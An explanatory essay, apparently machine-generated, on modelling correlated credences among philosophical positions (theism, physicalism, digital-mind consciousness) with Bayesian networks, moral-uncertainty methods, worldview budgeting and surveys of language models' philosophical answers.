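An arrow from theism to physicalism means that the developer has stated the credence in physicalism separately for the case where God exists and the case where he doesn't, not that one causes the other. The developer could reverse the arrow by giving physicalism a credence of 0.55, and theism a credence of 0.018 if physicalism is true and 0.42 if it is false. Every combination of the two positions would keep the same credence. The better direction is usually the one that makes the conditional credences easier to judge. Whichever way the arrow points, evidence about either position can change the credence in the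 other, as when the discoveries about the brain lowered the credence in theism.

The strongest assumptions in the network come from the arrows it leaves out. It has no arrow from theism to the claim that an upload would be conscious, so theism can affect the credence in that claim only through physicalism. If physicalism were certainly false, learning whether God exists would not change the credence that an upload would be conscious.

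Someone who rejects physicalism because God gives each person a soul has little reason to expect a computer to receive one. Someone who rejects it for Chalmers's reasons may well expect a good enough upload to be conscious. So if physicalism is false, the probability that a computer could be conscious depends heavily on whether God exists.

Adding the missing arrow means replacing the single figure of 0.38 with two, perhaps 0.15 if God exists and 0.55 if not. The model would also need two figures for the case where physicalism is true, but both can stay at 0.78. The overall credences remain about 0.60 that an upload would be conscious and about 0.40 that the user would survive. But if the model learned that God exists, its credence in her survival would fall to about 0.12 rather than 0.27. A developer who checked only the separate credences would not notice the difference between the two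 networks.

Networks can also represent claims that rely on the same method. Suppose two claims both depend on whether intuitions about imaginary cases are reliable, and the credence that they are is 0.5. Each claim has a credence of 0.7 if intuitions are reliable and 0.3 if not. If the network has arrows from reliability to both claims and none between the claims, the joint credence in the two claims is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. It would be 0.25 if the claims were independent, so they are positively correlated, with a coefficient of 0.16. Given whether intuitions are reliable, the claims are uncorrelated, as they should be.

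When arrows from two independent claims point to a third, evidence about the third can link the first two. In Freeborn's example, a low reading links the air pressure to the barometer's accuracy. Philosophical arguments often have this structure, because a surprising conclusion can count against either of two premises. If a philosopher rejects the conclusion and becomes surer of one premise, she has to become less sure of the other.

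### Correlations that cannot all hold

A developer might list a correlation for every pair of claims instead of drawing a network, then have software find a joint credence that matches, but sometimes none exists. Huber and Marić give the example of three yes-or-no claims, each with a probability of 0.5, where every pair has a correlation of −0.4. Any one of these correlations is possible, but no joint credence has all three.

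Two claims match if they are both true or both false. As with evenly split survey answers, the chance of a match is (1 + r) ÷ 2, or 0.3 for a correlation of −0.4. Among any three claims, at least two must match, because there are only two truth values. The three matching probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1, but here they add up to 0.9. For the sum to reach 1, the average correlation between three such claims must be at least −1/3.

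Strong positive correlations also limit what the other correlations can be. If three claims each have a probability of 0.5, and the first correlates at 0.8 with each of the other two, then those two must correlate with each other at 0.6 or more.

The standard test for a set of correlations misses these problems. It checks that no weighted sum of the variables would have a negative variance, and three correlations of −0.4 pass. Passing guarantees that the correlations are possible for variables that follow the bell curve, but not for yes-or-no claims. Huber and Marić cite an earlier paper by Chaganty and Joe, who argued that researchers had made errors in published calculations by assuming the guarantee also holds for yes-or-no data.

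*An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025) notes that very little is known about which sets of correlations are possible for most other kinds of variable, but Huber and Marić give the complete answer for yes-or-no claims with even odds. They start from extreme cases in which only one pattern of answers and its exact opposite can occur, each with probability 0.5. There are four such cases for three claims and 16 for five. A set of correlations is possible if and only if it is a weighted average of the correlations in these cases, which a computer can check by linear programming.

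When the credences are not all 0.5, a developer can apply the same method to the combinations. The unknowns are the credences in the 16 or 32 combinations, which must be at least 0, add up to 1, and reproduce every separate credence and every pair's joint credence. If the program finds no solution, the inputs are inconsistent and at least one has to change. Inconsistency is a real risk when one correlation comes from the 2009 survey, another from the 2020 survey and a third from an expert's judgment. Even correlations from a single survey may be inconsistent, because different people skipped different questions.

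Even when pairwise correlations are consistent with each other, they don't fully determine the joint credence. In Converse's example from politics, a government can do any two of raising spending, cutting taxes and improving the budget balance, but not all three. A table of pairs can't show this, because every pair is possible. If three claims each have a credence of 0.5 and no pair is correlated, the credence that all three are true can be anything from 0 to 0.25. It is 0.125 if the three claims are fully independent.

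So a developer who starts from credences for pairs of positions needs a further rule. A common rule is to choose the joint credence with the highest entropy, which spreads credence as evenly as the inputs allow. This is sensible if there is no known connection among three or more claims, but the developer has to enter any contradiction like the one in Converse's example separately.

### Networks that describe what people think goes together

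Psychologists and sociologists also draw belief networks, but their links describe how people's beliefs are connected, whether or not the connections are justified. Converse thought these connections are more social than psychological, and least of all logical. He reported that Americans who wanted more government welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes, even if that meant putting off important things. A network built from their answers would link the two positions positively, even though the need to pay for more services is a reason not to cut taxes.

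*Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture* (Boutyline, 2017) includes a study with Stephen Vaisey of the links between 40 political beliefs. Boutyline and Vaisey used data from the 2000 American National Election Study to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that people's political opinions grow out of their ideas about how to raise children. If the theory is right, beliefs about parenting should be at the centre of the network of beliefs.

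Boutyline and Vaisey defined the length of a link between two beliefs as 1 ÷ r², where r is their correlation, so strongly correlated beliefs are close together. A correlation of 0.5 gives a length of 4, and one of 0.2 gives 25. If two beliefs correlate at only 0.2, the shortest route between them may therefore run through a third belief that correlates at 0.5 with both, for a total length of 8. They measured each belief's centrality by the share of shortest routes that passed through it.

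People's description of themselves as liberal or conservative was on 35% of the routes. The next most central belief, about limited government, was on 12%, and the three questions about parenting were on 7% combined. When Boutyline and Vaisey redrew the sample of respondents 1,000 times, ideological identity was the most central item every time. They concluded that people use their political identity to decide which other opinions to adopt.

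This is good evidence about how political beliefs are organised, but a developer shouldn't copy the network into a model's credences. The item at its centre is the label people give their own politics. Knowing that someone calls herself a conservative helps predict her view of gun control, but it isn't evidence about whether gun control saves lives.

Other researchers have modelled how beliefs change under pressure from one another. Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, borrowed their model from the physics of magnets. Each belief has a value b from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and each pair of beliefs has a coupling ω, which is positive if the two go together and negative if they conflict. The energy of belief i measures how badly it fits with the others:

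Hᵢ = −Σ ωᵢⱼ bᵢ bⱼ

Suppose someone fully agrees that vaccines are safe and that drug companies care only about money, and the coupling between these beliefs is −0.2. The energy of her belief about drug companies is then −(−0.2 × 1 × 1) = 0.2. If she switched to complete disagreement with that belief, the energy would fall to −0.2. In the model, the probability of this switch is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔH)), where ΔH is the change in energy and β is higher when people pay more attention to their beliefs. Here ΔH is −0.4, so the probability is 0.60 if β is 1 and 0.88 if β is 5.

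To test the model, Dalege and van der Does asked 979 Americans about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines four times over about a month. Between the second and third rounds, participants read material on the safety of both. People whose beliefs had high energy were more likely to change them, in ways that reduced the energy. For many participants, higher energy also went with more reported discomfort. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) describes energy as potential dissonance, which people feel only if they pay enough attention to the inconsistency.

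The couplings were partial correlations, estimated from changes in beliefs after removing stable differences between individuals. They are therefore closer to dependence within one mind than ordinary survey correlations are. However, Dalege and van der Does had to assume that the group's couplings also hold for each person. The coupling between the belief that scientists think modified food is safe and the belief that God approves of it was negative. This may describe how some people feel, but it would be a strange inference to build into a model.

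Energy also doesn't depend on which beliefs are true. Reversing every belief in the network leaves all the products, and therefore the energy, unchanged. Someone who thinks vaccines are safe and effective and trusts the drug companies has the same energy as someone who holds the opposite view on all three points. Dalege and van der Does left out the term for a person's independent leaning towards each belief because they were interested in the couplings.

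The model in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) differs most clearly from a Bayesian network when there is no new evidence. In the model, beliefs are positive or negative links between concepts, and a positive belief grows stronger if it fits the beliefs around it. In a Bayesian network, a credence changes only when evidence arrives, because the joint credence already includes how the claims fit together. Raising a credence again because the claim fits the others would count the same support twice.

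### Links built from arguments

Many philosophers say they seek reflective equilibrium to make their beliefs fit together. They start with judgments that seem right, look for principles that explain them, then give up some judgments that conflict with the principles and adjust the principles until nothing needs to change. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a model a computer can run.

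The model starts with a list of sentences on a topic and the deductive arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A pair of commitments and theory gets a score for each of three qualities. Account is how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity is higher if few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is how far the commitments preserve the ones she started with. In the main examples, the total score is:

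0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

One example has seven sentences, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4 and s5 and rules out s6, while s2 implies s5, s6 and s7 and rules out s4. Someone who starts by accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5 contradicts herself, because s2 rules out s4. By the end of the process, she has given up s2 and adopted s1 as her only principle. She keeps s3, s4 and s5, which s1 explains.

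Another person starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent but have no principle in common. Two end states are now equally good, one based on s1 and the other on s2, and chance determines which she reaches. Two people with the same starting judgments and arguments can therefore end up with rival packages without either making a mistake.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95% of these runs reached a state with the best possible total score. When they varied the weights on the three qualities instead, 88% did. Agreement between people is harder to achieve. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled communities and found it surprisingly difficult for them to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every individual was guaranteed to reach one.

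This approach is attractive to a developer because every link comes from an argument that someone can inspect. Each valid argument also requires a joint credence of 0 for any combination in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. In the example, any combination in which s1 and s2 are both true must also get 0.

But the model produces sets of accepted sentences, not credences, and it treats all of a person's starting commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for commitments would be easy to add. A more serious limitation is that the model links sentences only deductively. Theism does not entail that physicalism about the mind is false, so the model would not link the two without a further premise. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a later version could include inductive arguments.

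A developer can already use deductive arguments with uncertain premises to limit some credences. Suppose that theism, together with the premise that God would give people immaterial minds, entails that physicalism is false. If the credence in that premise given theism is 0.7, the credence in physicalism given theism can be at most 0.3.

### Choosing where the links come from

A developer can use expert judgments, arguments or surveys to estimate how strongly positions are linked, and each source tends to produce its own errors.

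Experts can give conditional credences directly, but their answers may not be consistent. Someone who puts physicalism at 0.55 overall, 0.25 if God exists and 0.50 if he doesn't has made a mistake, because the overall figure must lie between the other two. Experts may also answer an easier question, such as what share of theists are physicalists, instead of how likely physicalism is if God exists. Converse expected most Americans in 1964 to know that communists were supposed to be atheists, but he expected no more than a quarter to even try to explain the connection. Asking experts for their reasons as well as their numbers helps to catch such substitutions.

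Repeated questioning can also strengthen the links it is meant to measure. Converse describes an experiment in which William McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire, without telling the students that the parts were connected. When the students answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less. In the study of food and vaccines, beliefs became more interdependent over the month, and the largest increase came before anyone had read the material on safety. The first answers are the best guide to what experts already think, but the later, more considered answers may be better for giving a model good credences.

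Links built from arguments leave out connections that nobody has stated yet, and they depend on which arguments the developer includes. A list drawn up by physicalists may contain every argument from theism against physicalism and none of the replies from Christian materialists. Developers can also easily treat a valid argument as a strong link even when one of its premises is doubtful.

Surveys can fill some of these gaps, but their results also reflect respondents' politics, temperament and training. They also make it easy to mistake a correlation between scores for a correlation between claims.

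The safest approach is to use surveys to find pairs worth examining, arguments to decide which pairs get an arrow, and experts to judge how strong each link should be. Capitalism and a biological view of race would get no arrow unless someone produced a good argument connecting them, despite their correlation of 0.37. Theism and physicalism would get one, but its strength is open to dispute. The table shows the effect of different judgments, keeping the starting credences at 0.20 and 0.55:

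| Credence in physicalism if God exists | Joint credence | r | Theism after physicalism rises to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.20 |

An expert who takes Christian materialism seriously might choose 0.25 or 0.40, which would make the link much weaker than the survey correlation suggests. If experts disagree this much, the developer should keep the whole range, because the evidence about the brain could lower the credence in theism by between 0.03 and 0.10.

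## Using correlated credences in a decision

The correlations between claims in a developer's joint credences often don't affect what anyone should do. Whether they do depends on how the claims combine to make an action worthwhile, and on whether anyone can learn more before acting.

### When a correlation changes the choice

Suppose a company is deciding whether to protect a class of digital minds, for example by promising never to delete them. It has a credence of 0.5 that these systems are conscious and 0.6 that they have desires of their own. If the correlation between the two claims is 0.4, the formula for joint credences gives a credence of about 0.40 that both are true, compared with 0.30 if they were independent.

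How the company should use that number depends on what makes protection matter morally. On one view, protection matters only if the systems have conscious desires, which requires both claims to be true. On another, either consciousness or desire is enough. On a third, the additive view, each is a separate reason for protection and the reasons add up. The table uses an assumed value of 100 units for protection when it matters, or 100 units for each true claim on the additive view.

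| Moral view | Expected value if independent | Expected value if r is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 30 | 40 |
| Either is enough | 80 | 70 |
| Each adds value | 110 | 110 |

The correlation makes the claims more likely to be true together and more likely to be false together, so it raises the expected benefit of protection when both claims are needed and lowers it when either is enough. It changes the decision only if the cost of protection lies between the expected benefits with and without the correlation. If both claims are needed and protection costs 35 units, the company should protect the systems if the claims are correlated but not if they are independent. If protection costs 20 units, the company should protect them either way.

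The company can check any decision that rests on two claims in the same way. Let a be the value of acting if only the first claim is true, b the value if only the second is, and a + b + c the value if both are, counting the value as 0 if neither is. The correlation changes the expected value by the interaction, c, times the change in the joint credence, which is about 0.10 here. When both claims are needed, c is 100. When either is enough, c is −100, because a second true claim adds nothing. When the values add, c is 0, and the company can calculate the expected value from the two separate credences.

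Even then, the correlation changes the spread of possible outcomes. The chance that protection achieves nothing rises from 20% to 30%, the chance that it is worth 100 units falls from 50% to 30%, and the chance that it is worth 200 units rises from 30% to 40%. A company that wants to avoid wasting its money has to consider this change, but one that cares only about expected value can ignore it.

The correlation can also matter on the additive view if the company can investigate first. Suppose protection costs 50 units and a study could settle whether the systems are conscious. If the claims were independent, protection would still be worth 60 units after a negative result, so the company would go ahead whatever the study found. Because the claims are correlated, a negative result also lowers the credence that the systems have desires to about 0.40, so protection is worth only about 40 units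 and the company should drop it. The study has an even chance of preventing a loss of about 10 units, so it is worth up to about 5.

### Hedging against a package

Correlation matters most to someone who divides their resources among several positions. Suppose a foundation funds five projects, each of which succeeds if and only if a different philosophical position is right, and gives each position a 50% chance of being right. It can expect 2.5 successes however the positions are correlated. But the chance that all five projects fail is about 3% if the positions are independent, and 50% if they form a package that is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

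Most packages are less tightly correlated than that, but weak correlations between pairs can still add up to a substantial risk that every position is wrong. Suppose each of five positions has a 72% chance of being right if some shared principle is true and a 28% chance if it is false, and the principle has a 50% chance of being true. Any two positions then have a correlation of only 0.19, but the chance that all five are wrong is about 10%. If the chances are 85% and 15% instead, the pairwise correlation is 0.49 and the chance that all five are wrong is about 22%.

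The foundation can reduce this risk by replacing one of the five projects with one that succeeds only if the package is wrong. If the positions are either all true or all false, this guarantees at least one success. If they are independent, the chance that every project fails stays at one in 32, so a foundation that ignored the correlation would have no reason to make the replacement.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

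Philosophers have studied decisions like these mostly as a problem about moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by our credence in each. A theory with a low credence can therefore determine which option we should choose if much more is at stake on that theory than on the others.

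In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend maximizing expected choice-worthiness in cases where this is possible. They argue against rivals including My Favourite Theory, the view that people should follow whichever theory they find most credible. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness isn't always possible because it requires a common scale for different theories, and some theories only rank options without specifying how much better one is than another.

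A complete moral theory combines answers to several questions, such as whether animals count and whether future people count. A credence in the theory is therefore a joint credence in those answers, and someone has to decide how they are linked before applying the rule. This holds even though at most one theory on a list of complete theories can be true and their credences add up to 1.

### Podgorski's dependence problem

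Moral claims can also be linked to factual ones, and the usual way of calculating expected choiceworthiness then gives absurd results. Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* shows this with two cases. In one, an angel brings Heloise a box and tells her that opening it will have a very good result. In the other, a devil brings her a box and tells her that opening it will have a very bad result. Both know what is good, and Heloise knows they are honest. She should obviously open the angel's box and leave the devil's shut.

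Heloise then hears a squeal from the box, which tells her that it contains one of two imaginary animals, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. According to theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. According to theory B, these values are reversed. Since she trusts her visitors, she has these joint credences:

| Combination | Angel's box | Devil's box |
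|---|---|---|
| Theory A is true and the box holds an azzip | 0.5 | 0 |
| Theory A is true and the box holds a buzzip | 0 | 0.5 |
| Theory B is true and the box holds an azzip | 0 | 0.5 |
| Theory B is true and the box holds a buzzip | 0.5 | 0 |

The usual method uses only her separate credences, which in both cases are 0.5 for each theory and 0.5 for each animal. On theory A, opening either box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Theory B gives the same figure, so the average is also −0.5, compared with 0 for leaving the box shut. Using this method, she would wrongly refuse the angel's present. Even the cautious principle of doing whatever every plausible theory recommends gives the wrong answer here.

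Podgorski solves this by calculating each theory's verdict with credences conditional on that theory. The angel's box certainly holds an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true. Theory A values an azzip at 1 and theory B values a buzzip at 1, so the expected value of opening the box is 1. The same calculation gives −2 for the devil's box. This method also fixes My Favourite Theory, and it changes nothing when facts and values are independent.

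Less fanciful cases have the same structure. Podgorski imagines a friend, Ulrikke, who is wise and spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she thinks worthiest. Someone who became convinced that relieving poverty matters most would have more reason to expect her at the homeless shelter. With digital minds, someone who learned that being biological has no special moral importance might become less confident that only living things can be conscious. Suppose the company has a credence of 0.6 in the moral claim that non-biological minds count fully and 0.5 in the claim that the systems are conscious, with a correlation of 0.4. The usual method multiplies 0.6 by 0.5, which gives a credence of 0.30 that both claims are true. Podgorski's method multiplies 0.6 by the credence in consciousness given the moral claim, about 0.66, which gives 0.40.

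Podgorski also uses the problem against philosophers who think moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what people ought to do. They could condition on whichever theory is true, though not on each theory Heloise takes seriously. Podgorski objects with a story in which only pleasure and suffering matter, but Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable. Tom proposes stealing a book that they both believe contains all the moral truths. If the book proves Tom wrong, he will go on a destructive rampage. Huck expects the book to prove Tom wrong, so he expects the theft to be both wrong and harmful. But if we condition on the true theory, the book will almost certainly please Tom, so Huck ought to steal it.

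*Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) defends the philosophers whom Podgorski criticises, arguing that they can escape even stronger versions of the problem. The dispute is over whether moral uncertainty matters at all. A developer who thinks it does can make an easy improvement by using conditional credences, since this does no harm when the claims are independent.

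### Budgeting by worldview

Some organisations divide their resources between whole worldviews instead of setting credences for separate claims. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder, Karnofsky, set out the approach in the blog post *Worldview Diversification* (2016), which defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs include views about facts, morality and method, which Karnofsky notes can be very hard to separate.

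Karnofsky's main argument for dividing money among worldviews is that money has diminishing returns. In some causes, he guesses, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Ten times that sum would do 5 × 2 = 10 units of good if it all went to the best worldview, and 5 + 9 = 14 if it were divided equally. Correlation between the worldviews doesn't affect this argument, because the total is just the sum of the good done under each. But the worldviews must be roughly comparable in value. If the best were 100 times as good as the others, backing it alone would do 200 units of good and dividing the money only 109.

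Another benefit Karnofsky mentions is that a funder with ten very different long shots can hope for at least one success. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65%. But he concedes that the bets share some reasoning, and this correlation limits the benefit. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared reasoning is sound, and each bet has a 20% chance if it is and none if it isn't. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. Ten failures would also lower the credence that the shared reasoning is sound from 0.5 to about 0.10.

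Open Philanthropy later described its choice in terms of two questions: whether to give animals significant moral weight or count only humans, and whether to judge grants by their effect on the long-term future or by nearer results. The possible answers combine into four worldviews, but Open Philanthropy thought the two long-termist ones were similar enough in practice to share a budget, which left three.

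Both questions partly turn on method. Open Philanthropy observes that someone might count only humans because they distrust speculative estimates of animals' moral weight, and might focus on the near term because they distrust speculation about the distant future. That gives a reason to link the answers. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.6 in giving animals weight and 0.5 in long-termism, and divides its budget in proportion to its credences:

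| Budget | Share if independent | Share if r is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist | 50% | 50% |
| Near-termist, including animals | 30% | 20% |
| Near-termist, humans only | 20% | 30% |

The correlation reverses which of the two near-termist budgets is larger, even though the funder's view on each question stays the same. Besides credences, Open Philanthropy considered practical goals, unusually good opportunities and deals that the worldviews would make if they were separate agents.

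It had another reason for keeping the budgets separate, which better joint credences can't remove. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human or not at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and campaigns for hens win easily because they are so cheap. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so charities for humans win. The two calculations use the same credences and differ only in the unit of value.

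### Rethink Priorities' moral parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a tool that implements this approach as a simulated parliament. A user chooses worldviews and gives each a number of delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates then divide money among projects, and the tool provides 19 hypothetical examples.

Each worldview combines settings on five questions: which creatures count, whether it matters when people exist, whether preventing harm matters more than creating good, what makes outcomes valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse. The tool scores each project by how well its effects match a worldview's settings.

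Rethink Priorities tried the tool with delegates based roughly on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, in which about two-thirds of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. The results depended heavily on the voting rule. My Favourite Theory favoured projects to reduce global catastrophic risks. Maximising expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and two methods that give each worldview its own share of the budget spread the money widely. The survey asked people only which view they identified with most, so the mix of delegates reflects how views differ between people, rather than one person's uncertainty.

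The bundles can leave out combinations of views that should be represented. In a parliament with ten of the tool's Kantians and ten utilitarians who count animals and accept risk, a risky project that helps only humans would do badly with both groups, because the Kantians dislike the risk and the utilitarians can do more good by helping animals. But someone who gives even odds to animals counting and, independently, even odds to risk being acceptable has a credence of 0.25 that animals don't count and risk is acceptable. That worldview would favour the project, but it has no delegates. Real philosophers hold mixed positions too. Christine Korsgaard, for example, is a Kantian who argues that we have duties to animals. Users can edit the worldviews, but they first have to notice what is missing.

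### The Digital Consciousness Model

Rethink Priorities has also led work on a model that handles disagreement about consciousness in a similar way. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 13 "stances", some of them scientific theories and others more informal perspectives. Thirteen experts rated how plausible each stance was on a scale from 0 to 10:

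| Stance | What it treats as evidence of consciousness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Computational analogy | Information processing like a human's | 5.9 |
| Higher-order thought | Representations of one's own mental states | 5.8 |
| Biological analogy | Broad similarity to living organisms | 5.5 |
| Global workspace | A central store that broadcasts information to specialised processes | 5.4 |
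| Cognitive complexity | Rich, interconnected processing | 5.3 |
| Embodied agency | Using perception to control a body | 4.8 |
| Simple valence | Representing things as good or bad | 4.3 |
| Attention schema | A model of one's own attention that helps control it | 3.9 |
| Recurrent processing (perceptual) | Feedback loops that refine perception | 3.9 |
| Person-like | Seeming like a person in conversation | 3.8 |
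| Recurrent processing (pure) | Processing loops of any kind | 3.2 |
| Integrated information | Causal powers that don't reduce to those of the parts | 1.9 |
| Field mechanisms | Electromagnetic fields that affect thinking | 1.7 |

The model calculates a separate probability of consciousness under each stance. It starts by giving every system a one-in-six chance of being conscious. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as a model of itself or a carbon-based body. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence or attention, and each stance specifies how strongly those features count for or against consciousness.

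For the large language models of 2024, the results ranged from 0.02 on the biological analogy to 0.57 on cognitive complexity. Shiller and colleagues then averaged across the stances, first with equal weights and then with weights proportional to the experts' ratings, which put about 11% of the total on computational analogy and about 3% on field mechanisms. With either weighting, the median probability was 0.08 for the language models and 0.85 for humans. For chickens, it was 0.47 with equal weights and 0.49 with the experts' weights. They warn against taking these results literally because the figures depend heavily on the starting probability, and they put more trust in the comparisons between systems. In August 2026, *The Economist* published results from the same model with newer data and a calibration step.

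The model includes no correlations between stances. Taking a weighted average implies that exactly one stance is right. Shiller and colleagues say the stances exclude one another in a somewhat trivial sense, because each is defined by its own exact rule for weighing the features. They acknowledge the list is incomplete, since it leaves out theories such as panpsychism and any that nobody has thought of yet.

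This makes the results sensitive to how finely the list divides similar ideas. With equal weights, the two recurrent processing stances together get 2/13 of the weight, or about 15%. If they were one stance, it would get 1/12, or about 8%. The experts' ratings also form clusters. Ratings of computational analogy and higher-order thought correlate at about 0.60, though with only 13 experts the true correlation could be much lower or higher. The model averages each stance's ratings separately, so it does not account for this pattern.

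Ignoring the correlation between ratings does little harm when estimating the probability that one system is conscious. Each stance contributes its weight times its own probability, so this is another case in which the values add. The correlation affects how much the experts' individual conclusions would differ, but has little effect on the average.

Questions about two systems at once are different. The stances most favourable to language models are among the least favourable to chickens, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stance gives a language model 0.50 and a chicken 0.30, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.80, and both stances have equal weight. The averages are 0.26 for the language model and 0.55 for the chicken. If we then learned that chickens are conscious, the second stance would look more plausible, and the probability for the language model would fall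 to about 0.15. The published averages don't show this dependence, although the separate results for each stance imply it.

*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness*, a blog post about the model, notes that people who think chickens are conscious should be less inclined to think that language models are. Yet people seem to do the opposite: almost everyone its author knows who believes one is conscious is more likely to believe the other is too. One possible reason is that people differ in how strict their standards for consciousness are. Shiller and colleagues point out that any of the stances can be applied strictly or liberally, and that they chose a middle course for all of them. Someone unsure how strict to be has a reason to correlate the two beliefs positively, because a liberal standard would make both chickens and language models more likely to be conscious. The model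 leaves out that uncertainty, so the positive correlation among people needn't be a mistake.

Within each stance, the model makes two other independence assumptions, which have opposite effects. First, it treats related indicators as separate evidence for a feature, which risks counting the same evidence twice. For example, evidence that is three times as likely if a system is conscious as if it is not should raise a probability of one in six to 0.375, but counting it twice would raise it to 0.64. Second, in each simulation the model randomly sets each indicator as present or absent, independently of the others. If experts give two indicators probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, both will be present in 72% of simulations. But if the less likely indicator occurs only alongside the other, both should be present in 80%. Shiller and colleagues think this assumption produces too few simulations in which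 most indicators are present or most are absent, so the model probably understates the extremes.

### Whole worldviews or separate claims

Working with whole worldviews makes a decision manageable, because a committee can discuss five worldviews in an afternoon but not all 1,024 combinations of ten claims. It also keeps each position consistent. Suppose three worldviews have equal credence. One holds that the digital minds are conscious and have desires, another that they are conscious but have no desires, and the third that they have desires but aren't conscious. If the company settles each claim separately by majority, it will accept both, each with two-thirds support. It would then protect the digital minds even if protection matters only when both claims are true, which only one worldview holds.

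The cost is that a short list of worldviews can exaggerate how closely claims are linked. Suppose the company recognised only a generous worldview, on which both claims are true, and a sceptical one, on which neither is. Its credences of 0.5 and 0.6 can't both survive this, since the claims are now true or false together, so it might compromise on 0.55 for the generous view. The table compares the results with those from the joint credences:

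| Method | Credence that both are true | Credence that at least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Two whole worldviews | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the joint credences are right, forcing the claims into two worldviews produces a larger error than ignoring the correlation, because it gives no weight to the mixed positions. The company has a credence of about 0.20 that the systems have desires without consciousness and 0.10 that they are conscious without desires.

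The company could fix this with little extra work by adding the two mixed positions as separate worldviews. With more claims, it could use the interaction test to decide which mixed positions to add. If the value of protection is the sum of what each claim contributes, leaving out mixed positions does not change its expected value, as long as the worldviews still give each claim the right overall credence. If the value depends on a particular combination of claims, the company needs to include that combination even if no well-known philosopher defends it.

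## Measuring how a model's philosophical views hang together

A developer who has chosen joint credences for a model needs to know how far the model's current views differ from them. Researchers have taken three kinds of measurement that are easy to confuse. In the first, they ask a model for its own answers. In the second, they use it as a simulated respondent, telling it to answer a survey as a described person would. In the third, they ask it to estimate how views correlate among people.

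A model could correctly give different numbers when it predicts philosophers' views, simulates a group of philosophers, and reports its own credences. For example, support for capitalism and a biological view of race are correlated among philosophers, probably for political reasons. A well-informed model should expect a philosopher who holds one of these views to be more likely to hold the other, and a group of simulated philosophers should show the same pattern. But unless someone finds a good argument connecting the two views, the model's own credence in one should not change when it supposes the other is true.

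### A model's own answers

The simplest test is to give a model the PhilPapers survey. In January 2025, *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey* compared one set of answers from each of five models. All five accepted physicalism, moral realism and compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism.

One answer per question is weak evidence, however. In that test, GPT-4o said it would push the man off the footbridge to save five people. A public dashboard from February 2026 shows five runs of the 2020 survey for each of several models, including GPT-4o. No model chose to push him in any run. Chance or the wording of the prompts could explain the difference.

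On some questions, the models on the dashboard differed sharply from philosophers:

| Position | Models | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what exists have answers, but not deep ones (deflationary realism) | 83% | 28% |
| There is a hard problem of explaining why physical processes produce experience | 90% | 62% |
| Society should revise its racial categories | 83% | 32% |

The first two positions are an unusual pair, but they are consistent because the hard problem is about explanation rather than about what exists. If every run answered both questions, at least 73% of runs must have accepted both positions, because 83% and 90% add up to 73 points more than 100%. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect almost the same overlap, about 75% (0.83 × 0.90). When nearly every run gives the same two answers, we can therefore learn almost nothing from their popularity about whether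 the model links them.

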